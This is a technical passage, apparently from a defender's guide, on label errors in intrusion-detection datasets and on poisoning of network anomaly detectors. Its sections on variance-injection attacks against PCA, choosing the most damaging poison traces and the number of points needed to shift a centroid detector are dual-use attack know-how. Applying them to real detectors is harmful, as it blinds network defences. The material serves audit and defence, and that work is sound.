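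Two more re-examinations followed in 2022. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, Lanvin and colleagues reported duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that the institute had carried out but mislabelled. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues found many more errors in both datasets, reconstructed the labelling rules and released corrected versions. In their published code, *CNS2022 Code*, they tell users to delete one capture file from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because it repeats the previous day's traffic. They also include labelling scripts that separate the effect of wrong labels from that of faulty flow extraction, which the 2021 comparison had only partly separated.

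The newer dataset also contains failed attacks. According to *NetSentry* (2022), the flows labelled as FTP password guessing and as one type of slow denial of service contain only packets that open or reset connections. The researchers removed the mislabelled traffic and recorded new password-guessing attacks to replace it.

Datasets from other institutes also contain labelling errors. In *Poster: Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) manually checked 67 attack classes in five datasets, including both CIC ones. Twenty classes contained mislabelled flows, and in six of those, more than half the flows were mislabelled. The team concentrated on attack labels, so these counts are little evidence of how many attacks are hidden in benign traffic.

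High benchmark scores had hidden much of this. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024), Flood, Engelen and colleagues compared a neural network for denial-of-service traffic with a random forest that used only three features. Both reached an F1 of 0.997 on CICIDS2017, and most of their errors were failed connections. When the researchers removed those flows, the random forest made no errors. The dataset's denial-of-service attacks had all targeted a single web page, so they were uniform enough for even a simple model to separate them from benign traffic. The models' few errors were therefore a good way to find wrong labels.

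Corrected versions need checking as well. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists corrected datasets from two groups. One group fixed CICFlowMeter and the other rewrote it, so "corrected CICIDS2017" can mean different data. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks a standard active timeout, which ordinary flow software uses to split long connections into several records. A detector trained on its output may therefore receive flows in a company's network that are divided differently from those in its training data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release and still removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 unique port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 port-scan flows in the 2021 correction.

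### Drawing an audit sample and estimating the error rate

Nobody can inspect millions of flows by hand, so an audit has to work from a sample. A single random sample is not enough, because it can miss a rare class entirely. A random sample of 300 from the 442,952 attack flows in the table above would contain 0.46 cross-site scripting flows on average, and most likely none, although 96% of that class needed a new label.

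The auditor should divide the records by class, source and period, and draw a random sample from each group. These divisions match the causes of error, since a broken script affects one source, a wrong clock affects one period, and a failed attack affects one class. If this produces too many groups, the auditor should prioritize small attack classes and new sources.

The auditor who relabels the sample should not see the existing labels or the detector's scores, because people tend to confirm an answer they have already seen. The auditor also needs better evidence than the original labeller had, such as full packets, logs from the machines involved, or the attack tool's record of what succeeded. A second person should label part of the sample independently. If the two often disagree, the labelling rules are too vague for the audit to give a reliable error rate. Some flows will remain undecidable.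 The auditor should report these separately and calculate the error rate twice, once counting all their existing labels as correct and once counting them all as wrong.

To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group's error rate by the total number of flows in the group. In a hypothetical audit, the auditor checks 300 of 900,000 benign flows and finds 3 label errors, checks 300 of 100,000 denial-of-service flows and finds 6, and checks 100 of 1,000 web-attack flows and finds 80.

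| Group | Flows | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 900,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 9,000 |
| Denial of service | 100,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Web attack | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 800 |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 700 | 89 | 1.2% | 11,800 |

Dividing 89 errors by 700 checked flows would give an error rate of 12.7%, more than ten times the weighted estimate, because the audit deliberately checked a large share of the worst group. The group rates are more useful than the total, since the web-attack labels are unusable but contribute less than a tenth of the estimated errors.

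A sample without errors doesn't prove that the labels are clean. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 records can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. In a set of a million flows, that still allows about 10,000 wrong labels. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free records. The limit applies only to the group that the auditor sampled. If the 300 records consist of 30 from each of ten classes, the limit for any one class is about 9.5%.

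Random samples measure common mistakes well but are likely to miss rare ones. If an attacker had planted 250 flows among a million, a random sample of 300 flows would include at least one of them only about 7% of the time.

### Finding likely errors with confident learning

A trained model can help auditors decide which other records to check. Confident learning, introduced by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, looks for records whose label disagrees with a confident prediction from a model that was not trained on them. It also estimates how many labels are wrong.

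1. Split the records into, say, five parts. Train a model on four parts, have it predict the fifth, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. These are out-of-sample probabilities. A model that had trained on the record might simply have memorised its wrong label.
2. Calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the models gave that class across all records that carry its label.
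3. Assign each record a likely label, namely the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, take the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the record out.
4. Count the records in a table of given labels against likely labels. Those where the two differ are the suspects.

In an invented set of 1,000 flows, 900 are labelled benign and 100 malicious. The model gives the flows labelled benign an average 0.90 probability of being benign, and those labelled malicious an average 0.70 probability of being malicious. These averages become the thresholds for the two classes. A flow labelled benign with a 0.85 probability of being malicious exceeds the malicious threshold, so the method flags it as a suspect. A flow labelled benign with a 0.60 probability of being malicious reaches neither threshold, so the method does not flag it, though a simple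 majority rule would. Separate thresholds matter because models often predict rare classes with less confidence.

| Given label | Likely benign | Likely malicious | Left out | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 720 | 20 | 160 | 900 |
| Malicious | 6 | 54 | 40 | 100 |

The table shows 26 suspect labels, but some records could not be checked, so the total number of errors is estimated by scaling up each row. Of the 740 benign labels that could be checked, 20 look wrong, which suggests about 24 errors among all 900. Of the 60 malicious labels that could be checked, 6 look wrong, which suggests 10 among all 100. The estimated total is about 34 errors in 1,000 labels, or 3.4%.

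These estimates depend on the quality of the probabilities. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested on 19 tabular and text datasets whether it helps to calibrate a model first, which means adjusting its probabilities so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The paper found that calibration helped, but used a validation set with clean labels, which a defender would have to build. Near-identical flows should also stay in the same part of the split. Otherwise the model learns the wrong label from one copy and predicts it for another, so the error is missed.

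The main weakness of confident learning is that it can only find an error if similar records carry the right label. Suppose every flow from one botnet is labelled benign. A model trained on any part of the data learns that such flows are benign and confidently predicts "benign" for the rest, so the table shows no errors. The same happens if every flow in an attack class comes from a failed attack, as in the two classes that *NetSentry* removed.

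The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the record's class. Labelling rules break this assumption because they fail on particular kinds of record, as the calibration study points out. In the original CICIDS2017, the botnet labelling errors were all on failed or empty connections. A method that does well on randomly flipped labels may do much worse on errors like these.

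Newer methods use other signals from the model but have similar limits. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examines which of a neural network's parameters each record would change in further training. The method compares this pattern of changes with the average pattern for each class. A record with a wrong label tends to fit another class better than the class it is labelled as, but if most of a class is mislabelled, its average is misleading.

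A person needs to check the suspects from any of these methods before anyone deletes or relabels them, because rare but correct records also look suspicious, possibly including the only examples of a new attack. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can fail to correct an error or introduce a new one. Defenders should keep the old label next to the new one, with the reason for the change, so that they can undo a bad correction. The suspects also can't replace the random sample for estimating the error rate, because the method picked them for looking wrong.

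### Telling an accident from an attack

Once an audit has found a cluster of wrong labels, the defender has to ask whether someone planted them. On the public evidence, accident is the reasonable starting assumption, since researchers have found honest errors in many datasets and nobody has publicly documented the poisoning of a working flow detector. Several signs can suggest poisoning, but each also has innocent explanations.

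Defenders can most easily check whether the errors are concentrated in one source. Errors from a single analyst's account or a single outside contributor are more worrying than errors from every sensor that runs the same software. But a faulty sensor or a badly trained analyst can also produce errors concentrated in one source. Timing helps to distinguish such mistakes from poisoning. If the errors begin on the day of a software update, the update is the likely cause. If they begin when a new contributor appears and stop just after a retraining, the defender should investigate the contributor.

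Near-duplicates are weaker evidence of poisoning in flow data than they were in the ransomware case on VirusTotal, because port scans and denial-of-service tools produce thousands of almost identical flows. They are more suspicious when they come from unrelated machines or contain a combination of values that no common program produces.

The direction of the errors shows who could gain from them. A wrong clock causes errors at both ends of an attack window, where some hostile flows are marked benign and some benign flows are marked hostile. Someone who wants to hide one botnet needs only that botnet's traffic to be marked benign. But an incomplete list of hostile addresses also produces errors that help a single botnet, even if its operator did nothing to cause them. An attacker who wants to discredit the detector may prefer errors that look random.

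The data alone often cannot show whether a wrong label was a mistake or an attack, because a training file stores the label but not how it was assigned. Suppose 500 botnet flows are labelled benign. The address list may have been out of date, the botnet's operator may have moved to a new server knowing the list was slow to update, or an insider may have edited the labels. All three can produce the same 500 rows, and no statistical test on those rows can then tell them apart.

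To find out why labels are wrong, the defender needs evidence from outside the labelled file. The most informative test is to rerun the original labelling program on the stored packets, with the address lists and software versions used at the time. If it produces the same wrong labels, the fault lies in the rules or their inputs, though an outsider may still have exploited it. If it produces the right labels, something changed them afterwards. Access logs may show which account made the change, but they can't distinguish the account's owner from someone who stole it. The defender can set the affected records aside before knowing the cause, but should keep an untouched copy, since correcting the labels in place would destroy the evidence.

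## Testing how an anomaly detector responds to attacks in its "normal" data

An anomaly detector can learn to accept attacks hidden in its training traffic, and that traffic has no attack labels to audit. Defenders can rarely prove that weeks of recorded traffic contain no attacks, but they can add a known amount of attack traffic to a copy of the training data, retrain the detector, and measure how many more attacks it misses.

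### How to run the test

The steps below adapt the protocol that Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) used in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*.

1. Set aside a test set of benign traffic and attacks, and leave it unchanged, since precision and F1 depend on its mix of traffic.
2. Put other attacks in a separate pool for contaminating the training data. Keep all flows from one attack session on the same side of the split, because near-identical flows on both sides would exaggerate the damage.
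3. Train on the normal data alone, then at rising contamination rates such as 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. To make attacks a share α of the final set, add αn/(1 − α) attack records to n normal ones. With 100,000 normal flows, a rate of 1% takes 1,010 attack flows and a rate of 10% takes 11,111.
4. Retrain several times at each rate with different random samples and starting values, because single results vary by chance.
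5. Plot the recall for each type of attack and the false-alarm rate against the contamination rate, and note the number of added flows.

When testing, the defender should set the alarm threshold the same way as in daily use, because contamination can ruin the threshold even if the model still works. Suppose the threshold is set so that 1% of training records score above it. If 2% of the training records are attacks and they still get the highest scores, the threshold falls in the middle of the attack scores. The detector then misses about half of similar attacks. It also raises almost no false alarms, so a sudden drop in false alarms after retraining can be a warning sign.

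### Results for six deep-learning detectors

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues tested six neural-network detectors at contamination rates of 0%, 5%, 8% and 12%, with 20 runs at each rate. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two older datasets. KDDCUP, which is more than 20 years old, simulates a military network, and NSL-KDD is a version of it with the duplicate records removed. The table gives the average F1 on two of the datasets.

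| Model | What it treats as a sign of an attack | NSL-KDD, 0% | NSL-KDD, 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DUAD | Rebuilding error of an autoencoder that repeatedly drops loosely grouped training records | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.675 | 0.437 |
| DAE | Rebuilding error of an autoencoder | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.630 | 0.420 |
| NeuTraLAD | Poor agreement between a record and learned variations of it | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.248 |
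| ALAD | Rebuilding error in a system of competing networks | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.495 | 0.350 |
| DAGMM | Low probability under a mixture of bell-shaped distributions | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.417 | 0.159 |
| DSEBM | High value of a learned "energy" score | 0.934 | 0.785 | 0.329 | 0.318 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, NeuTraLAD lost the most points and DAGMM lost the largest share of its clean score. DAGMM also did worst on KDDCUP, where its F1 fell from 0.938 to 0.407. The researchers explain that it cannot handle outliers, so the attacks distort its estimate of which records are common. DUAD kept its score on NSL-KDD, probably because its clustering removed many of the added attacks. The clustering failed on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks closely resemble benign traffic.

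The KDDCUP results warrant caution because the models learned attack traffic as "normal" and had to detect benign traffic. Four-fifths of the dataset's records are attacks, so the researchers swapped the labels to make "attack" the rare class.

DSEBM seems the most stable model on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but it performed badly from the start. Given the test set's proportions, a detector that flagged every flow would have an F1 of at least about 0.33. DSEBM, NeuTraLAD and DAGMM all scored lower than that at 12% contamination. The researchers report choosing each threshold for the best F1 on a fifth of the test set. This should never do worse than flagging everything, so their search probably did not cover all possible thresholds. Choosing a threshold this way also requires labelled attacks, so the results don't measure the damage that contamination does to a threshold set from training scores.

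A separate test on the autoencoder shows why the defender should plot each attack type. The researchers contaminated 1% of the training set with a single type of attack. Botnet traffic lowered the overall F1 from 0.63 to 0.53, and the autoencoder then detected no botnet traffic. Denial-of-service traffic lowered F1 to 0.50, and distributed denial-of-service traffic, which comes from many machines, lowered it to 0.57. A random mixture of attacks at 5% had a less uniform effect. The autoencoder was better at detecting some attacks, including infiltration, but it misclassified more benign traffic.

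The 1% rate amounts to about 68,000 flows, based on the dataset's stated size, so a few stray flows may not be enough. An infected machine that contacts its controller every ten minutes makes 144 connections a day, so about 470 such machines would be needed to produce that many flows in one day. A defender should also test much lower rates, which this study did not.

### Constraining what the autoencoder learns

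Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, propose a protection for the autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder minimises only the rebuilding error, so it can store normal records and attacks in different parts of its compressed representation and learn to rebuild both. The proposed version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖².

Here *x* is the original record, *x̂* is the rebuilt one, and *z* is the compressed form. The second term penalises compressed forms that lie far from a centre *c*, which the network learns during training. The weight of this penalty is λ. Normal records are the majority, so they should determine the centre and gather closely around it. Attacks should then be more scattered and harder to rebuild.

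With 12% contamination, the constraint raised the autoencoder's F1 from 0.813 to 0.918 on NSL-KDD and from 0.234 to 0.420 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Adding it to DUAD made almost no difference on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 at that rate, with F1 at 0.437 with the constraint and 0.433 without it.

The autoencoder's improvement on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is doubtful. The constrained models' average scores on this dataset are identical, at every contamination rate, to those the 2022 paper reports for the ordinary autoencoder and DUAD. The 2022 paper describes its autoencoder as already having a penalty on the compressed form, so some of its results may come from constrained models under another name. The autoencoder's NSL-KDD result does not have this problem, but that dataset represents modern attacks poorly.

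The 2024 study also covered newer datasets from networks of connected devices. On one of them, CIC-IoT23, NeuTraLAD had the best clean score, an F1 of 0.852, but lost more than 30% at 12% contamination. Nkashama and colleagues report that the constrained models held up better, but a defender who compared only clean scores would have chosen NeuTraLAD. On a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the models' clean scores were higher than on the original, but they fell steeply as contamination rose.

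### Poisoning a detector that monitors system calls

The attacks in these experiments were a random sample, but an attacker can select the records that do the most damage. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) tested this in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal records and flags everything outside it. Their detector monitored system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Each record, or trace, contained the relative frequency of each type of call over a period of activity.

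They compared three ways of choosing attack traces to add to the training data, all of which assume that the attacker knows the model:

- Nearest first takes the attacks closest to the boundary, which are also the ones most likely to enter the training data by accident.
- Furthest first takes the attacks furthest from the boundary, in order to shift it as much as possible.
- ALFA, short for adversarial label flips attack, searches for the combination of attacks that does the most damage together. The researchers adapted it from an attack on supervised classifiers.

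The test data contained equal numbers of normal and attack traces, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Furthest first did the most damage, lowering accuracy to about 50% before the added attacks reached a tenth of the number of normal traces. Nearest first did little until the number of added attacks passed a threshold that varied between applications. ALFA had a fluctuating effect and took more computation than furthest first. Adding extreme attacks is therefore a useful worst case for a contamination test, while adding borderline ones is closer to accidental contamination.

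Some of the datasets seem too small for these experiments, which casts doubt on the results. The highest poisoning ratio was one attack trace for every five normal ones. For the web-server data, that requires about 150 attack traces, but the dataset has only 91 to 125 for each attack, and the test set needed about 83 of them. Unless the researchers trained on fewer normal traces than they describe, they must have repeated attack traces or used some for both poisoning and testing. Testing on traces from the training set would make the poisoning look more effective than it was. Only one of the five cases, an attack on a CouchDB database, clearly had enough attack traces for the whole experiment, but its test set contained only about 50 traces.

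Zhang and colleagues then cleaned the training data with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups of records. It treats a record as a core record if at least a set number of others lie within a set distance. Records near a core record also belong to its cluster, and the rest are outliers. If DBSCAN finds one cluster, the cleaning program deletes the outliers. If it finds several, the program flags the data for an expert to review. With a distance of 0.3 and a minimum of 100 neighbours, accuracy returned almost to its original level in all five cases. For the attack that added a user account, accuracy was 0.85 before the poisoning and 0.84 after cleaning.

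Results on the same attack depended on the distance measure. Straight-line distance gave 0.84, another common measure gave about 0.76, and two others worked poorly. The researchers used normal data to help choose the settings, but found that the same settings suited all the applications they tried.

The minimum of 100 neighbours explains part of the success. An attacker who adds 75 traces far from the normal ones cannot form a cluster, however similar the traces are, so DBSCAN discards them all. It would also discard traces of a legitimate but rare activity, such as a monthly backup, if there were fewer than 100 similar ones. The detector might then raise false alarms on the next backup. An attacker who places traces close to the normal ones has a better chance of keeping them in the cluster.

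### Poisoning a detector gradually

If a detector retrains regularly, an attacker can spread the poisoning over many rounds of training. Researchers have studied this on detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. In a large network, each measurement lists the traffic volume on every link at a given time. Most of the variation follows a few patterns, such as the daily rise and fall in use, and PCA represents these patterns as directions.

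If *y* is a measurement minus the average, and the columns of *P* are the chosen directions, the alarm score is

‖y − PPᵀy‖².

The detector scores each measurement by the squared length of the part that the normal patterns do not explain. A flood of traffic between two points usually changes the link volumes in a way that these patterns do not explain, so it gets a high score.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) describes an attacker who controls one entry point to the network and plans a flood for the following week. To make PCA include the direction of that flood among the normal patterns, the attacker first spends a week sending extra traffic along the same route in highly variable amounts. The variation matters more than the volume because PCA identifies the directions in which traffic changes. At the next retraining, one of the normal directions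 shifts towards the attacker's route.

Poisoning works by reducing the angle between the flood's direction and the normal patterns. Suppose the flood changes the measurement by 100 units, and the detector raises an alarm if the normal patterns leave more than 40 unexplained. At an angle of 80°, about 98 units remain unexplained, and the detector raises an alarm. If poisoning reduces the angle to 20°, only about 34 remain, and the detector misses the same flood.

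A week of strong extra traffic might trigger an alarm, so *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also studied an attacker who starts with a little extra traffic and raises the amount at each retraining. Each new model accepts slightly more variation than the last, so the next increase looks less unusual. Discarding flagged traffic before retraining does not stop this, because each increase is small enough to pass the current model. Comparing each new model only with the previous one can miss the change, so a defender should compare it with a much older one as well.

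The defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces PCA with a robust method that limits the influence of extreme values. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring deviations from the average, so a few large bursts can dominate. If 95 measurements deviate by 1 unit and five deviate by 20, the average squared deviation is about 21, of which the five bursts contribute 20. The median deviation, a robust measure, is still 1. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the robust detector withstood poisoning and, when poisoned, had a much lower false-alarm rate than the original. However, a median is reliable only while extreme values are a minority.

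A contamination test can include gradual poisoning. The defender retrains the detector many times, each time adding slightly more of the unwanted traffic and discarding whatever the current model flags. The defender then records how many retrainings it took before the detector missed a chosen attack.

### How many records it takes to move a detector

Experiments cover only the attacks that someone tried, so researchers have also calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned records for three methods, including the one-class support vector machine and DBSCAN. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) derives exact limits for a simpler detector.

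The detector stores the average of its training points, called the centre, and flags any point further from the centre than a fixed radius. It updates the centre with every new point it accepts. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a certain attack has to drag the centre towards that attack. Points outside the radius have no effect because the detector rejects them. The most effective poison therefore lies just inside the radius, in the direction of the attack.

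Suppose the detector starts with *n* points and keeps all old ones. Each attack point then moves the centre by one radius divided by the number of points stored so far. That number keeps growing, so each attack point has less effect than the one before. After *i* attack points, the centre has moved by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. To move it by *D* radii, the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) points.

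A detector that keeps everything adapts slowly to legitimate changes, so many systems discard old data. In the simplest version, each new point replaces one average old point, and the number of stored points stays at *n*. Every attack point then moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, and the total shift is

i/n.

The table compares the two for a detector with 1,000 stored points, if no legitimate traffic arrives during the attack.

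| Shift in radii | Attack points needed if the detector keeps all old points | Attack points needed if each new point replaces average old data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all old data makes it much harder to shift the detector's centre a long way. To move it three radii, the attacker needs about 19,000 points instead of 3,000. Keeping old data hardly helps against small shifts, which may be enough to get an attack accepted. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) measured how far the centre of a detector trained on 1,000 legitimate requests had to move before it accepted 20 real attacks on web servers. The distance was only 0.06 to 0.18 radii.

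Other ways of discarding old data do not solve the problem. Removing a random point has the same effect on average as removing an average one, and removing the oldest point offers about as little protection. Kloft and Laskov expected better protection from removing the stored point most similar to the new one, since this preserves the variety of the data. In simulations, however, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. With 250 stored web requests, the attacks succeeded after at most about 88 replacements, equal to 35% of the number stored.

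### Limiting the attacker's share of traffic

These calculations assume that the attacker sends all the new data. In practice, legitimate traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. If a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker, the expected shift never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is the point where the two forces balance. Each attack point pushes the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, and each legitimate point pulls it back on average by 1/*n* of the distance it has moved. The further the centre has moved, the stronger the pull.

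An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii on average, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25 radii. A shift of three radii would take 75%. Storing more points slows the centre's approach to the limit and reduces random variation around it, but does not change the limit itself. With 1,000 stored points and a 5% share, the centre moves about 94% of the way to the limit after 3,000 new points, of which only about 150 come from the attacker.

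An attack fails on average if it requires a larger shift than this limit. (One sentence in the 2012 paper reverses the inequality, which must be a slip because it contradicts the rest of the analysis.) For the 20 web attacks, the formula gives the minimum share of traffic an attacker needs as 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

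The formula assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate points. In reality, moving the centre pushes some legitimate traffic outside the radius on the opposite side. The detector rejects this traffic, so it no longer pulls the centre back, and the attack speeds up. The rejected traffic also causes false alarms, which the defender can monitor. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a maximum α, the defender stops the updates and restores an earlier model. The limit on the expected shift then becomes

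(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With an attacker's share of 5% and a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit on the shift is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the simpler formula. Monitoring false alarms keeps the limit almost as tight as it would be if the detector accepted all legitimate traffic. Defenders still need to limit the attacker's share, because the formula allows an ever larger shift as that share approaches 100%.

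Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate before updating the detector. In their experiments, they measured this rate on requests they knew to be legitimate, so a defender needs a trusted reference set to do the same.

An attacker would need a lot of traffic to reach a share of 5% to 15% on a busy public server, but on an internal server with a few hundred requests a day, one infected machine could supply enough. A cap on each machine's contribution, like the per-user limits that Bursztein recommends, would make this harder. The formulas also depend on legitimate traffic keeping the same average. If a company installs new software during the attack, its legitimate traffic may move the centre too, possibly in the attacker's direction.

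### How injected attacks differ from real contamination

A contamination test measures how the detector responds to attacks the defender already knows, but the attacks hidden in real recordings may be different. Attacks from a public dataset can have packet sizes or timing that never occur on the defender's network. The detector may then separate them from local traffic for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the test will underestimate the damage a local attack would do. Replaying attacks on the defender's network reduces this problem.

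Unaltered attacks also do less damage than poison designed for a particular detector, as the noise used against Polygraph showed. A sharp fall in recall at 1% contamination is good reason to reject the model, but even if recall barely changes at 10%, an attacker who crafts each record might defeat the model with far fewer poisoned records.

The plot's starting point is also uncertain, because the supposedly clean recordings may already contain attacks. If a botnet was active throughout the recordings, the detector will miss its traffic even at a nominal contamination rate of 0%, and adding more of that traffic will change little. An attack that is merely hard to detect produces the same low, flat line, so the defender has to check the recordings themselves for contamination to tell the two cases apart.

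## Finding the contaminated period by retraining on slices of time

A defender can check old traffic recordings for contamination by training the same detector on different stretches of them. If the detector works well after training on most stretches but badly after training on a few, those few need a closer look. Researchers at the University of Granada tried this on UGR'16, the public dataset whose supposedly normal traffic contained a botnet.

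### The botnet in UGR'16

The UGR'16 dataset comes from a Spanish internet provider with mostly business customers. The training part covers about 13 billion connections from 18 March to 26 June 2016. The researchers recorded the test part in July and August, when they launched denial-of-service attacks and port scans and mixed in botnet traffic that others had captured elsewhere.

The dataset's builders used blacklists and three anomaly detectors to search the provider's traffic for real attacks, but they missed a botnet. A 2021 doctoral thesis identified it in the June data. Medina-Arco and colleagues later traced its start to the last days of May, when traffic began to rise on IRC, a chat protocol that some botnets use to receive commands. IRC traffic stayed high until mid-June.

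Researchers measured the damage by training KitNET, an anomaly detector, on three spans of the data and testing each version on the July and August traffic.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Denial of service detected | Scans from four machines detected | Botnet detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 75% | 17% | 27% | 34% | 51% | 4% |
| March and April | 90% | 66% | 76% | 64% | 72% | 74% |
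| March to May | 87% | 23% | 36% | 56% | 57% | 1% |

Adding May to the training data cut recall from 66% to 23% and F1 from 76% to 36%. Botnet detection fell from 74% to 1%, while detection of the other two attack types fell much less. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 98% and precision by three points, so a defender watching only those two measures would have seen little wrong.

The version trained on March alone also did badly, though nobody has reported a hidden botnet in that month. The March recording covers only two weeks, which was probably too little for KitNET to learn from. A low score alone therefore doesn't show contamination, and a fair comparison needs training periods of equal length.

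### How KitNET scores traffic

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, introduced an intrusion detector light enough to run on a simple router. KitNET is the part of it that scores traffic. It groups features that tend to rise and fall together and gives each group to its own small autoencoder. The rebuilding error for a group is the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / n),

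where *xᵢ* is the true value of a feature, *x̂ᵢ* is the rebuilt value and *n* is the number of features in the group. If an autoencoder rebuilds three features with errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the RMSE is about 0.017. With errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, it is about 0.29.

A final autoencoder takes all these group errors as input and rebuilds them, and its RMSE is the anomaly score. This makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations of errors. If the errors of two groups normally rise together but only one rises, the final autoencoder rebuilds the pair badly, even if neither error is unusual by itself.

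In the UGR'16 experiments, each record summarised one minute of the provider's traffic in more than a hundred counts, such as the number of flows to web ports. KitNET learned from 70% of each training period, and the remaining 30% was used to set the alarm threshold at one standard deviation above the average. A botnet in the training period could therefore damage both the model and the threshold.

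Mirsky and colleagues had warned that Kitsune may miss an intruder who is already in the network during training. They proposed, as future work, scoring each record first and training only on those with low scores. For networks that may already be compromised, they advised running a signature-based detector alongside Kitsune.

### Growing the training window, then sliding it

Medina-Arco and colleagues (2024) evaluate each training period by F1 and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack record gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal records score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on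 where the defender sets the threshold.

The first step is to find a good length for the training period. The researchers removed all records already labelled as attacks, trained KitNET on the first days of the recording, tested it on the July and August data, then added another day of training data and repeated the process. They stopped when ten further days had brought no improvement. The scores swung widely at first, settled after about eight days, rose sharply after 20 and peaked at 40. They then fell by more than 15% when the training period reached 3 May. The researchers could not say whether an unknown attack or rare but legitimate traffic caused the drop.

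In the second step, the researchers kept the window at 40 days and moved it forward one day at a time until it reached the end of June. The first 40 days gave the best F1. At the eighteenth shift, F1 halved to 0.32, and at the twenty-ninth it reached its lowest value, 0.08. The paper dates these windows 6 April to 19 May and 16 April to 29 May. Both ranges span 44 days, possibly because the researchers overlooked a gap in the recording in early April when calculating the start dates.

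In the worst window, the AUC was still 0.8, meaning that KitNET scored the attack minute higher than the normal one in about four out of five pairs. Yet at the threshold in use, it caught almost none of the attack minutes. A defender who tracked only AUC would have underestimated the problem.

F1 for the botnet attacks alone fell at the same time as overall F1. Medina-Arco and colleagues conclude that the botnet had left traces by 19 May, about a week before the rise in IRC traffic. They do not report inspecting the flows from that week, so the earlier date is an inference from the scores.

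The two steps together train at most 2*n* models for *n* days of data. An exhaustive search would try every starting day with every length, which takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 models. For 100 days, that is 5,050 models instead of at most 200, and the researchers trained only 108 because they stopped the first step early. However, every window in the first step begins on the first day, so if that day is contaminated, every window is too, and the chosen length may be a poor one. The exhaustive search avoids this problem because it also tries windows that begin on later days.

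### Working out which days are bad

Suppose a defender has ten days of traffic, uses three-day windows, and the sixth day contains a hidden attack.

| Window | Contains day 6 | F1 (invented) |
|---|---|---:|
| Days 1–3 | No | 0.75 |
| Days 2–4 | No | 0.77 |
| Days 3–5 | No | 0.74 |
| Days 4–6 | Yes | 0.31 |
| Days 5–7 | Yes | 0.28 |
| Days 6–8 | Yes | 0.33 |
| Days 7–9 | No | 0.76 |
| Days 8–10 | No | 0.75 |

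The first window to fail ends on day 6 and the last one starts on day 6, so the contamination begins and ends on that day. If the attack had lasted through day 7, the window covering days 7–9 would have failed as well.

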